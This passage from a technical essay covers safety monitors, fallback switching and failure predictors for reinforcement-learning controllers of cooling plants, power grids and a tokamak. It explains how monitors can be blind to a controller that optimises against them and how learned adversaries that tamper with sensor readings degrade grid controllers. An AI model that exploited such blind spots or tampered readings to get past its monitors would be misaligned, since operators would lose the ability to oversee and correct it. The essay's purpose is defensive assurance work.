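The tank has only two variables, so with 100 values for each, an engineer can check all 10,000 combinations on a laptop. Ten variables would give 10²⁰ combinations, and the grid snapshots of Lehna and colleagues contain 4,295. Some methods avoid listing every state, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that they generally don't scale to complex systems and may find a set much smaller than the true one.

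An alternative is to check only the state that the plant is about to enter. The program simulates the proposed action and then the backup, and allows the action if the backup reaches a condition known to be safe without breaking a limit. For the tank at 280 cm, it would simulate one more minute at the current rate and then the backup, find that the level passes 300 cm, and hand control to the backup. This takes one simulation per decision instead of a map of every state. But the longer the recovery takes, the more a small error in the model or a measurement can distort the forecast.

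*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace a proof for the backup. If the backup's latest plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

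All these methods need a trustworthy model that runs fast enough and a safe condition for the backup to aim for. An operator who lacks either has to rely on a learned predictor, at least for part of the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as still out of reach, and proposes a simplex layer that combines verified limits with thresholds calibrated by testing. This combination makes sense for a cooling plant, where simple equations can model the water temperature and a learned predictor can detect problems they leave out. But a threshold calibrated by testing will miss some failures, so the part of the plant that depends on it has only statistical protection.

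### The safeguards in data centre cooling

Gamble and Gao listed eight safeguards when they announced that Google's AI was controlling data centre cooling directly. The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Both the AI and the local control system then check the chosen action against safety limits before it is carried out. The system also monitors those limits continuously and keeps the cloud and the building in constant communication. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes automatically and gradually to a "neutral state", which the announcement doesn't define. The conventional rules remain available as a backup, and staff can take over at any time.

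The automatic handover in this list happens after a limit has been broken. That would be far too late for an F-16, but a cooling plant usually has some cooling in reserve. In the earlier data hall example, the chilled water took 70 minutes to run out when the controller removed 10% too little heat.

There is more detail on the screening of actions in the commercial cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, who used a similar algorithm. Several networks predict the highest (or lowest) value that a measurement will reach after an action. For an upper limit u, the controller keeps the action only if

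μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the networks and α sets how much the spread counts. Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C, α is 2, and two actions both have an average prediction of 7.4 °C. If the networks differ by 0.1 °C for one action and 0.5 °C for the other, the totals are 7.6 and 8.4 °C, so only the action on which they agree survives.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements. At some steps these limits conflicted and ruled out every action, so any filter that enforces such limits needs a plan for what the plant should do when this happens. The engineers also had to handle stuck sensors and implausible readings, some of which they identified only after noticing that the plant had taken control away from the RL controller.

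The published results cover energy savings in more detail than the safeguards. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch, and say that they deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range. They call the system safe and dependable but don't say how often it handed over control or whether a handover ever failed. In the commercial trials, the RL controller kept within the limits about as often as the conventional one. The energy comparison leaves out the two hours after each planned handover to avoid crediting one controller with the other's effects, but an operator planning an automatic fallback would want to know what happens in those hours.

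### A grid has no neutral state

Cooling plants have an obvious backup in the conventional rules that ran them for years before RL. Power grids also have conventional methods, but leaving the grid alone is not safe. When Lehna and colleagues tested a controller that did nothing, the grid blacked out in nearly every simulated week. Demand keeps changing, so a pattern of connections that works at noon may overload a line by 6 p.m.

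The last automatic defence is the protection relay, which disconnects a line or generator when its current or voltage goes out of range. Relays protect equipment locally, so a relay that disconnects an overloaded line can start a cascade. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) makes the general point that giving each component its own simplex switch doesn't make the whole system safe, because the components interact. An operator who relies on relays as the fallback could therefore have a blackout even if the lines are undamaged.

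A real fallback for an RL controller that switches substations would have to restore a well-understood layout, redispatch generators, or both. Suppose the controller has split five substations. Grid2Op's default rules allow only one substation to change per five-minute step, so the fifth change comes at least 20 minutes after the first. An overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes. If the first few changes don't relieve the overload, the handover has come too late, even if the backup took over as soon as the overload appeared.

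Each split substation may move the grid further from any state that this fallback can recover. An operator could let the RL controller split another substation only if a simulation shows a safe way back to the standard layout, much as the 777 stays within the range of its older controller. This would rule out some topologies that relieve congestion well. For local distribution networks, Zhang's conventional optimiser is a more convenient fallback, although the uncertainty alarm switched control to it on most of the unusual days.

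### What switching costs

The most predictable drawback is lost performance. If a predictor gives six false alarms a day and the fallback keeps control for two hours after each, the RL controller runs the plant for only half the day and achieves about half its savings. A proven switch also loses performance when its recoverable set is too small, because it intervenes earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this loss for mobile robots. Their system computes a safe region for the current context while the robot runs and can choose among several backup controllers. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

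Another drawback is chatter, or rapid switching back and forth between controllers. Suppose the RL controller in the tank always tries to raise the inflow, and the switch returns control to it as soon as its action is safe again. Near the brim, the RL controller and the backup alternate every two minutes. The tank never overflows, but control switches 30 times an hour and the valve moves every minute. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and interrupted equipment among the consequences of chatter. A common remedy is a latch, which leaves the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the level falling to 250 cm. In the commercial cooling trials, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so a fallback that starts a chiller should normally be latched for at least that long.

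A needless handover can also make people disable the protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the F-16 system off. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To set the timing, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They concluded that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not be a nuisance.

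Another difficulty is that the fallback takes over when something is already wrong. A conventional controller may have run a plant well for twenty years, but only in states that its own decisions produced. The RL controller can leave it a plant that is close to an operating limit, with an unfamiliar combination of settings and equipment that can't restart for two hours. Engineers should therefore test the fallback from the states in which the switch hands over, since tests that start from normal operation would tell them little.

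### Prediction and control in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. High pressure produces more fusion but can set off a tearing instability, which breaks up the magnetic structure. The plasma may then collapse in a disruption, and in a large reactor even a few disruptions could permanently damage the wall. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an RL controller to prevent tearing instabilities and tested it on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

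They started with a neural network trained on past experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. This network then served as the simulator in which the RL controller learned to set the heating power and the shape of the plasma. With P for the predicted pressure, T for the predicted likelihood of tearing and k for a threshold, the reward was

P, if T is below k

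k − T, otherwise

With the threshold k at 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3 (in normalised units), the controller earned a reward of 2.3 when the predicted likelihood was 0.45, but −0.05 when it was 0.55. It therefore learned to raise the pressure while keeping the predicted likelihood just below the threshold. The prediction influences every action the controller takes, rather than triggering a handover to a backup when an alarm sounds.

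In a comparison run under conventional control, a tearing instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. Later analysis showed that the network could have predicted the instability 200 milliseconds ahead. RL controllers trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma free of disruptive instability until the planned end of the high-power phase.

The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, lost its plasma. The network could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the heating, but the power was already at a lower limit that the training had not included. As with the tank at 290 cm, the prediction was correct but the controller could no longer prevent the failure. Its caution contributed, because it kept cutting the power and often had no room left to cut further.

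Seo and colleagues report that all but one of the runs in the "before RL control" group disrupted. Two runs in the "after" group disrupted, one of them following an accidental loss of control over the plasma current. The "before" group includes runs that became unstable before the RL controller started, and the researchers didn't assign runs to the groups at random. Still, these were real plasmas with measured instabilities, so the results are stronger evidence than a simulation would be that a learned prediction can help prevent a fast failure.

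Some of the other evidence is weaker because it relies on the predictor used to train the controller. For example, Seo and colleagues took 1,000 samples from past experiments and found that the controller reduced the predicted likelihood of tearing in 98.6% of the unstable ones. The controller had learned to reduce that prediction, so the result shows that the training worked. It would look just as good if the predictor failed to recognize some conditions that lead to tearing.

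Training can even lead a controller to choose dangerous actions that the predictor misses. Suppose that 100 actions are possible in some state, of which 80 are dangerous and 20 are safe. Suppose also that a predictor with a 5% miss rate wrongly passes four of the dangerous actions and correctly passes all the safe ones. The controller then picks the action with the highest pressure among these 24. Since high pressure tends to go with danger, that action may well be one of the four. If so, the predictor will miss the controller's choice every time in this state, even though it misses only 5% of dangerous actions chosen at random. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues faces the same problem when it picks the best of up to 100,000 candidate actions, though its penalty for disagreement among the networks gives some protection.

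An operator who wants a check on such a controller needs a second predictor that plays no part in training the controller or choosing its actions. Using different measurements and failure records would help, because two networks trained on the same experiments may miss the same failures. Multiplying their miss rates could then underestimate the chance that both miss a failure. The second predictor stays independent only as long as nobody uses its warnings to improve the controller, which engineers will be tempted to do after it catches its first failure.

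## Keeping the predictor valid after deployment

A predictor's test results apply to one controller on one plant with working sensors. After deployment, engineers retrain the controller, the grid gains new lines and solar farms, sensors fail or drift, and someone may tamper with the readings. Some of these changes show within a day, but others can double the share of missed failures for decades before the operator can detect it from its own records.

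### When engineers retrain the controller

Lehna and colleagues trained their grid predictor on the failures of three controllers, and the type of controller was among its 30 most important inputs. A newly trained controller has no value for that input. Engineers could give the new controller the label of the version it replaces, but the predictor would then estimate the risk as if the old version were still in use.

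Changing the controller also changes the mix of failures, and therefore the predictor's miss rate. Suppose a predictor catches 95% of the failures with disconnected lines, 60% of those with a changed topology and 80% of the rest. It would miss about 14% of all failures with the mix that Lehna and colleagues found for the do-nothing controller, and 30% with the topology agent's mix.

The clearest measurements of this problem come from robots. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of robot arms under four control models. They trained a failure monitor on ten runs of one task, then switched the task and the control network without notice. The monitor scored a failing run higher than a successful one 62% of the time before the switch and 54% afterwards, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this, because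 it doesn't change which run scores higher.

The monitor was weak from the start, and the task and the network changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from the new network alone. The monitor also relied on the control network's internal signals, whose meaning changes when the weights change. A grid predictor that uses line loadings avoids this problem, as does the camera-based detector of Liu and colleagues. Both can still be wrong if the new controller fails in new ways.

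Jadhav and colleagues refit only the last layer of the monitor after each run, using that run's outcome. This raised the score to 66%, compared with 61% for a monitor that started from scratch at the switch. The method suits a robot that completes or fails many tasks a day, but not a grid controller that fails once a year.

A controller can also change without retraining. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists how a policy is implemented as a separate source of shift, giving the example of rounding the network's numbers. A supplier who moves the same controller to cheaper hardware may therefore change some of its actions. In all these cases the operator at least knows the date of the change and can run the new version in a simulator before releasing it.

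### When the grid changes

New conditions can make an unchanged controller fail more often. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), an RL controller that allocates computing capacity never violated its service target under constant, periodic or steadily rising loads. It had 13.7 violations under bursty loads and 19.1 under sudden floods of traffic, neither of which was in its training. If new conditions raised a grid controller's failure rate tenfold, a predictor corrected for the old base rate would give probabilities about ten times too low.

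The grid may also differ from the model used in training. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects a classifier that decides when an RL controller should act. The simulation uses the layout of a real German low-voltage grid, the kind that supplies individual homes, with future numbers of solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. Only 10% of the connection points have sensors. The classifier, a random forest, uses their readings to detect whether any voltage or line loading on the grid is outside its limits. If so, the RL controller reduces some generation or consumption. The classifier detects present violations instead of predicting future ones, but it relies on its model and sensors as a predictor does.

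Hoppe and colleagues trained one version on an accurate grid model and another on a model with random errors, typically about 5%, in each line's electrical properties. They tested both on the accurate model, which stood in for the real grid. They also tested the first version with noise added to the sensor readings.

| Condition | Violations missed | False alarms | Reduction in total size of violations |
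|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model and readings | 0.3% | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| Half the expected sensor noise | 0.7% | 0.6% | 98.9% |
| Expected sensor noise | 1.2% | 1.4% | 98.8% |
| Errors in the grid model | 9.2% | 0.1% | 79.6% |

With the wrong model, misses rose about thirtyfold while false alarms fell by almost half, so an operator who judged the classifier by its false alarms would have thought it had improved. The classifier and the controller had both learned from this model. The errors apparently made the model's lowest voltages too high, so the classifier missed real violations and the controller cut too little power when it did act.

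Most of the overlooked violations were close to the limit, so the 9.2% figure makes them look more serious than they were. The miss rates also imply about 1,300 violations in the test, but the paper counts 726 before any control, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. A different set of random errors might have produced false alarms instead.

### Other operators' automation

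A controller's environment includes the decisions of other companies, which may also be automating. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed.

In the model, electricity producers and companies that buy power for groups of consumers take turns, in random order, adjusting how much they produce or consume. They usually choose an amount that benefits them, but occasionally pick a poor one. Players with AI can choose any possible amount, while those without it can only choose amounts close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve players of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting.

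With few AI players, the total benefit to all players rose to its highest level and mostly stayed there. With more AI players, it rose faster, but more of the simulations then fell into a much worse state. Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the AI players' wider range of choices. A player with a narrow range can make only small mistakes, which the next player can make up for, but a player with the full range can make a mistake too large for the others to correct. Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communication and a better chance of picking the best option) did not have this effect.

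The model leaves out line overloads and cascades, and represents "AI" only as a wider choice of actions, so a plain-language article from RAND overstates the work when it describes it as simulations of "a working power grid". Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they had adapted. The simulations can't predict when a real grid would get into trouble, but they show that a change that is harmless when one company makes it can have a different effect when many do. A predictor tested when two neighbouring companies used automation may need retesting when ten do. The operator won't know when that happens unless the other companies report it, and the RAND article recommends requiring companies to disclose any use of AI in the electricity system.

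### When sensors fail or drift

Ordinary sensor noise did little damage in the low-voltage study, but a persistent error can be much worse. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), a shifted sensor reading left a walking robot unable to move. Some versions of its controller recovered by continuing to learn during operation, but this also complicates failure prediction because the controller is in effect retrained all the time.

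Operators can detect some types of fault faster than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on an RL controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each fault began partway through a run, with 334 steps left. The ranking score below is the share of comparisons in which the detector rated a faulty moment as more abnormal than a normal moment at the same point in the run.

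| Fault | Best ranking score | That detector's delay (steps) | Fastest detector's delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Missing readings | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gradual drift in how the craft responds | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |

The detector that ranked drift and delays best rarely raised an alarm before the run ended, because its threshold was the highest score from normal flights. The fastest detector for delayed readings had a ranking score of only 0.533, so its early alarms were close to guesses.

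A standard method for slow changes is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous:

new g = max(0, old g + e − v − k)

Here e is the latest measurement of an error, v is its normal average, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. Suppose e is the difference between a line's sensor reading and the flow calculated from neighbouring sensors, v is 0 and k is 0.5 MW. If the sensor starts to read 1.5 MW too high, g grows by about 1 MW per step and reaches an alarm level of 12 MW in an hour. An alarm that sounds only when a single difference exceeds 5 MW would miss this fault. But in Mittag and colleagues' tests, CUSUM's average ranking score was 0.495, no better than chance, so the method's usefulness depends on the choice of e.

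### When someone tampers with the readings

The controller and the predictor often read the same data, so one false reading can mislead both. If a line's true loading is 1.02 but its sensor reports 0.93, a controller that acts only above 0.95 does nothing. A predictor that relies on overload durations finds no overload, so it rates the grid as safe when it is in danger.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, developed a way to test controllers for this weakness. They altered the readings that a grid controller received but left the simulated grid unchanged. The controller, a public one from the same family as Senior in the study by Lehna and colleagues, ran 35 episodes of up to four weeks on a 14-substation grid.

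The study defines robustness as how well the controller maintains its performance while its readings are wrong. It measures this by comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs on survival time, total reward, reward per action, and how many actions changed and by how much. Resilience is how well the controller recovers, measured by how far the reward and the state of the grid departed from those in the undisturbed run, how long the decline lasted, and how long the recovery took. Some disturbances imitated random faults, such as missing or wrong measurements lasting half an hour on average. Others were deliberate, and the most capable came from a program that had learned when and how to interfere.

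| Disturbance | Survival and total reward, compared with undisturbed runs | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Average recovery time of the grid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% to 80% chance of a new one per step | mostly above 90% | 6 to 27 | 24 to 28 hours |
| Deliberate small changes at every step | above 90% | 2 | 38 hours |
| Learned adversary | below 30% | 53 | 88 hours |

A controller that copes well with random faults may therefore fail under a deliberate attack. Under random faults, the controller also needed noticeably more actions to earn the same reward, which survival times don't show. An operator who counts actions could therefore notice a problem long before a blackout. Tjhay and colleagues tested one controller on one small grid, without a failure predictor, and did not settle what scores a controller should need for approval.

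The best defence for a predictor is its own measurements, taken by different sensors and sent over a separate connection. A program can also check all readings against physics, since the power flowing into a substation has to equal the power flowing out. If the readings are inconsistent, the system should report the risk as unknown and alert staff. These checks catch most faults and careless tampering, but not false readings that agree with one another. Tjhay and colleagues measure how often a change in each reading alters the controller's action, so the operator knows which sensors to protect first. They cite earlier work on encrypting the most influential meters, and other work on training models with disturbed data.

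### How long a doubled miss rate can go unnoticed

Suppose a predictor misses 20% of failures, and one of these changes raises that to 40%. A single missed failure is weak evidence of the change, because the predictor already missed one in five. The operator needs results from 35 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the predictor missed 12 or more of them, it has probably become worse.

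| Failures per year | Time to collect 35 |
|---|---|
| 52 | 8 months |
| 12 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 35 years |

Updating the test after each failure and stopping once the evidence is strong enough would cut the average number of failures needed to around 20, which is still 20 years for a controller that fails once a year. Better predictors take even longer to check, since detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 170 failures.

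False alarms are much easier to monitor than misses. If a predictor normally gives six a day, twelve or more should occur by chance on only about one day in 50, so a doubling of the rate is obvious within a week. But the low-voltage study showed that the false alarm rate can fall while the miss rate rises sharply.

After some changes, simulation removes the wait for real failures. If a simulated week takes a minute, collecting 35 failures of a controller that fails once a year takes about 30 hours on one processor. This is enough to test a retrained controller, but simulation can't show the effect of a solar farm or a sensor fault that the simulator leaves out. In those cases, the operator can count near misses, such as overloads that last at least ten minutes before the controller clears them. At one near miss a week, collecting 35 takes about eight months. But near misses are mostly slow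 overloads, so a predictor could keep predicting them well while getting worse at predicting sudden failures.

### A maintenance procedure

The predictor should first run for a few months with its warnings recorded but hidden from staff. This trial measures the false alarm rate in real conditions, and staff can't change the outcomes by responding to warnings. It provides almost no information about missed failures, because a three-month trial has only a 22% chance of including a failure if failures average one a year.

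From the first day, the system should log every warning, failure and near miss, along with the grid's state, the predictor's score, the staff's actions and the software versions in use. Without the versions, later analysis would mix results from different controllers.

After each intervention, engineers simulate what the controller would have done if left in charge, to recover the missing label of whether it would have failed. They should also simulate some hours in which nobody intervened and compare the simulated line loadings with the measured ones. A growing gap means the grid model is out of date, which was the most damaging error in the low-voltage study.

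If the predictor also estimates the probability of near misses, the operator can check its calibration once a month by comparing the expected number of near misses with the number observed. The expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities, using one prediction per horizon so that no event counts twice. If the sum is 40 but 65 near misses happen, chance is an unlikely explanation unless near misses come in clusters.

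The operator should separately check whether the controller's inputs have drifted from the training data. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) proposes this distance as a simple measure of drift and applies it to RL controllers of traffic signals, which perform worse under such shifts. For each value of an input, the operator calculates the share of readings at or below it in the training data and in recent data. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares. If 90% of midday solar readings in the training data were below 400 MW but only 60% are now, the distance is at least 0.3. The operator should compare data from the same time of year, such as June with June, so that seasonal changes aren't mistaken for drift. A large distance is a reason to retest, though it doesn't prove that the controller is dangerous.

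After any change to the controller, including changes to its fixed rules or hardware, engineers should test the predictor again to measure its miss rate. They should then reset the threshold and release the controller and predictor as a pair.

Finally, the operator should decide in advance when to withdraw the predictor, because people will be tempted to argue about the rules after a serious failure or a quiet year. The numbers below are examples.

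| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone has changed the controller without a new test | Withdraw at once |
| The predictor misses a failure of a kind it caught in testing | Withdraw until engineers can explain the miss |
| Alarms are above twice or below half their usual rate for a month | Retest within a week, or withdraw |
| An important input drifts by more than 0.3 | Retest with recent data |
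| An important sensor fails or disagrees with its neighbours | Report the risk as unknown until repair |

The second rule relies on an investigation because, at one failure a year, collecting enough data for a statistical test would take decades. If the operator let the controller run unattended only because it had a failure predictor, control should go back to the staff or the fallback controller when the predictor is withdrawn, and stay there until a predictor passes the tests again.

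## What assurance an operator can claim

An operator with a tested predictor, a response to its warnings and a plan for maintaining both still has to decide how much safer the plant has become. The basic calculation is short:

remaining failure rate = F × (1 − w·h)

F is how often the controller fails without the predictor, w is the share of failures that come with a timely warning, and h is the share of those warnings that the staff or the fallback controller handles successfully.

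### Halving the failures or cutting them tenfold

The winner of the 2021 grid competition sent a valid alarm in five of its eight failures. If operators could handle 80% of such alarms, they would prevent half of the failures (5/8 × 0.8). The table shows what share of failures would remain for other values.

| Warned of in time | 60% handled | 80% handled | 95% handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 63% | 50% | 41% |
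| 80% | 52% | 36% | 24% |
| 95% | 43% | 24% | 10% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 5% |

To cut failures tenfold, an operator must predict and prevent at least 90% of them (w·h ≥ 0.9), which requires predicting about 95% of failures and successfully handling about 95% of those warnings. If the operator handles only 80% of warnings successfully, even a predictor that never missed a failure would cut failures only fivefold. Improving the response can therefore be worth as much as improving the predictor, and it may be cheaper.

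F should be the failure rate with the plant's existing safeguards in place. Suppose that staff without a predictor would prevent 30 out of 100 failures, all of them slow overloads that the predictor also warns of. If they prevent 50 with the predictor, failures fall from 70 to 50, a reduction of 29%. The formula would give 50% if F were based on all 100 failures.

Needless interventions add failures of their own:

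remaining failure rate = F × (1 − w·h) + N·q

Needless interventions can cancel the benefit of predicting failures, because each one has some chance of causing a failure itself. Suppose a controller fails once a year and the predictor and response prevent half of those failures. If staff act on six false alarms a day, they intervene needlessly about 2,190 times a year, and the benefit disappears if more than one in 4,400 of those interventions causes a blackout. With ten false alarms a year, up to 5% of the interventions could cause a blackout before the benefit disappeared. A wrong message on a screen does little harm, but automatically switching controllers in the middle of a busy evening could easily cause a blackout more often than once in 4,400 times.

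### What a small number of failures can prove

With only eight failures, the competition winner's true warning rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. If operators handle 80% of warnings, they would prevent between 20% and 73% of failures, so "half" is a rough guess.

The quickest way to demonstrate a low miss rate is a test with no misses. If a predictor misses a share m of failures, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − m)^n. For m = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 299. An operator who wants to claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence therefore has to see the predictor catch 299 failures in a row. If the predictor misses one, the test must include 473 failures in total.

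A controller that fails once a year would take 299 years to produce 299 failures. A simulator that runs a week of operation in one minute could produce them in about 11 days on one processor, but they are useful evidence only if they are independent and representative of failures in service. Suppose that the simulator can't produce 3% of the failures that really occur, such as those caused by a runaway voltage, and that the predictor misses all of those. The predictor could catch all 299 simulated failures and still miss at least 3% of real ones.

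F is just as hard to establish. Zhan and colleagues' cooling controller ran for 2,000 hours without violating a safety limit. If violations occur at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as 13 a year, at 95% confidence.

An operator would need about 300 years without a failure to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the combined system fails less than once in 100 years. Testing the controller and the response separately appears to avoid such a long test. At the same confidence level, 30 years without a failure would show that the controller alone fails less than once in ten years, and 29 failures, all warned of and handled, would show that the response prevents at least 90% of failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for combining such results. One failure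 in ten years times 10% is one in 100 years, and the two 5% doubts add up to 10%, so the operator could make the 100-year claim with 90% confidence.

A controller that has run for 30 years without a failure can't provide the 29 failures, so they have to come from a simulator, an earlier version of the controller or an opponent program. The rule then holds only if the predictor does as well on the failures this controller will have as it does on those 29.

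### Hard cases, shared sensors and shared mistakes

Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the predictor's miss rate can greatly underestimate how often failures go unannounced. On a hypothetical grid, one evening in ten is hard, and the controller fails on 10% of hard evenings and never on easy ones, so it fails on 1% of evenings overall. To test the predictor, engineers provoke failures on evenings chosen at random. The predictor misses 5% of these failures on easy evenings and 55% on hard ones, which averages 10%. Multiplying 1% by 10% gives an estimate of one unannounced failure per 1,000 evenings. But the controller's own failures all come on hard evenings, where the predictor misses 55%, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.55, or about one in 180.

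Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for two systems, A and B, that both have to fail for harm to follow:

P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

pA and pB are the average failure probabilities of A and B, and θA and θB are their probabilities of failure on a particular case. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the example it is 0.45%, several times the product pA·pB, which is 0.1%. Engineers rarely know the covariance and can't easily estimate it. Experiments with software that separate teams wrote for the same task have repeatedly shown that the versions can't be assumed to fail independently. However, Littlewood and Rushby also point to the excellent record of Airbus flight controls, which use such diverse software.

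An operator who measures the miss rate on the controller's own failures doesn't need to estimate the covariance separately, because the measured rate already includes any dependence. LightGBM's estimated 20% is such a rate, for weak controllers in one simulator. The covariance has to be accounted for again if that rate is multiplied by the failure rate of a backup or relay measured somewhere else.

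An RL controller and its failure predictor usually share more than two separately written programs do, including the simulator and the sensors. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it monitors. Sharing inputs is convenient, but it limits how far the predictor can reduce the failure rate. If a fault in a shared sensor hides a problem from both about once in 20 years and the controller then fails, the combined system fails at least that often, even if the predictor catches every other failure.

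The link between a controller and its monitor can also be a weak point. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to prevent false alarms. An operator who silences a failure predictor whenever the RL controller reports high confidence would make the same mistake.

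### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Multiplying is legitimate in one arrangement. Littlewood became interested in it through the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer could plausibly claim that its design had no faults and attach a probability to that claim.

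Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. Whether A fails on a particular occasion varies with the occasion, but whether B is perfect does not. Once the two probabilities are known, a failure of A therefore carries no further information about whether B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby use this to derive a bound:

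P(system fails on demand) ≤ C + pA × (probability that B is imperfect)

C covers mistakes common to both, such as a misunderstanding of what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby's example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for the chance that B is imperfect, which gives a bound of 2 in 100,000. Making A and B each ten times better would only lower the bound to about 1 in 100,000, because C would not change. British assessors often refuse to accept claims below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby consider this a sensible allowance for such shared mistakes.

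A learned failure predictor can't easily take the place of B. The bound conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. A predictor that has missed even one failure in testing is certainly imperfect, so the formula gives it no credit. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a predictor that misses one failure in five is far from quasi-perfect.

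Verifying the predictor's code would not help much either. Engineers could prove that a computer evaluates several hundred decision trees correctly without learning whether the trees predict blackouts. A monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 had a similar problem. In May 1997, the crew were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft's roll rate had exceeded 40 degrees per second, which the monitor's designers considered implausible, so the monitor treated the reading as a sign of a faulty data connection and reset it. The reading was correct. The monitor worked as specified, but an implausible reading was a poor sign of a faulty connection. Littlewood and Rushby argue that how well a warning sign matches the event varies from case to case, so it has to be measured as reliability rather than judged perfect or imperfect.

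They also analyse false alarms, which only the monitor can cause. If a false alarm could be disastrous, the chance that the monitor is imperfect in that respect must be about one in a million, unless testing has also shown that an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one. They suggest that Flight 903 should not have had this type of monitor. For the A340, where an alarm would have sent the pilots to a checklist, a much weaker claim would be enough.

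In a cooling plant, an engineer could use a simple temperature trip that switches to a verified backup controller, as in the simplex architecture, and let the learned predictor act earlier. Suppose the RL controller fails once a year and the trip fails on 1% of demands. Without the predictor, both would fail together once in 100 years on average. A predictor that prevents half of the controller's failures would cut that rate to once in 200 years, as long as the remaining failures are no harder for the trip to handle than the ones it prevents. If the predictor prevents none, the rate stays at once in 100 years, provided that its needless interventions don't add demands on the trip.

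### When a better controller makes the system less safe

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a monitor remains useful as engineers train the controller further. They trained an RL controller to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser scanner that the controller did not have, and braked if a crash was imminent.

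Each version drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, and each trip ended in a crash or at the destination. The researchers then replayed the same trips with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The share of crashes it prevented corresponds to w·h. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which was the last.

| Measure | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
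| Ordinary traffic: crashes per km, controller alone | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share prevented by the monitor | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km, controller alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share prevented by the monitor | 75% | 60% |
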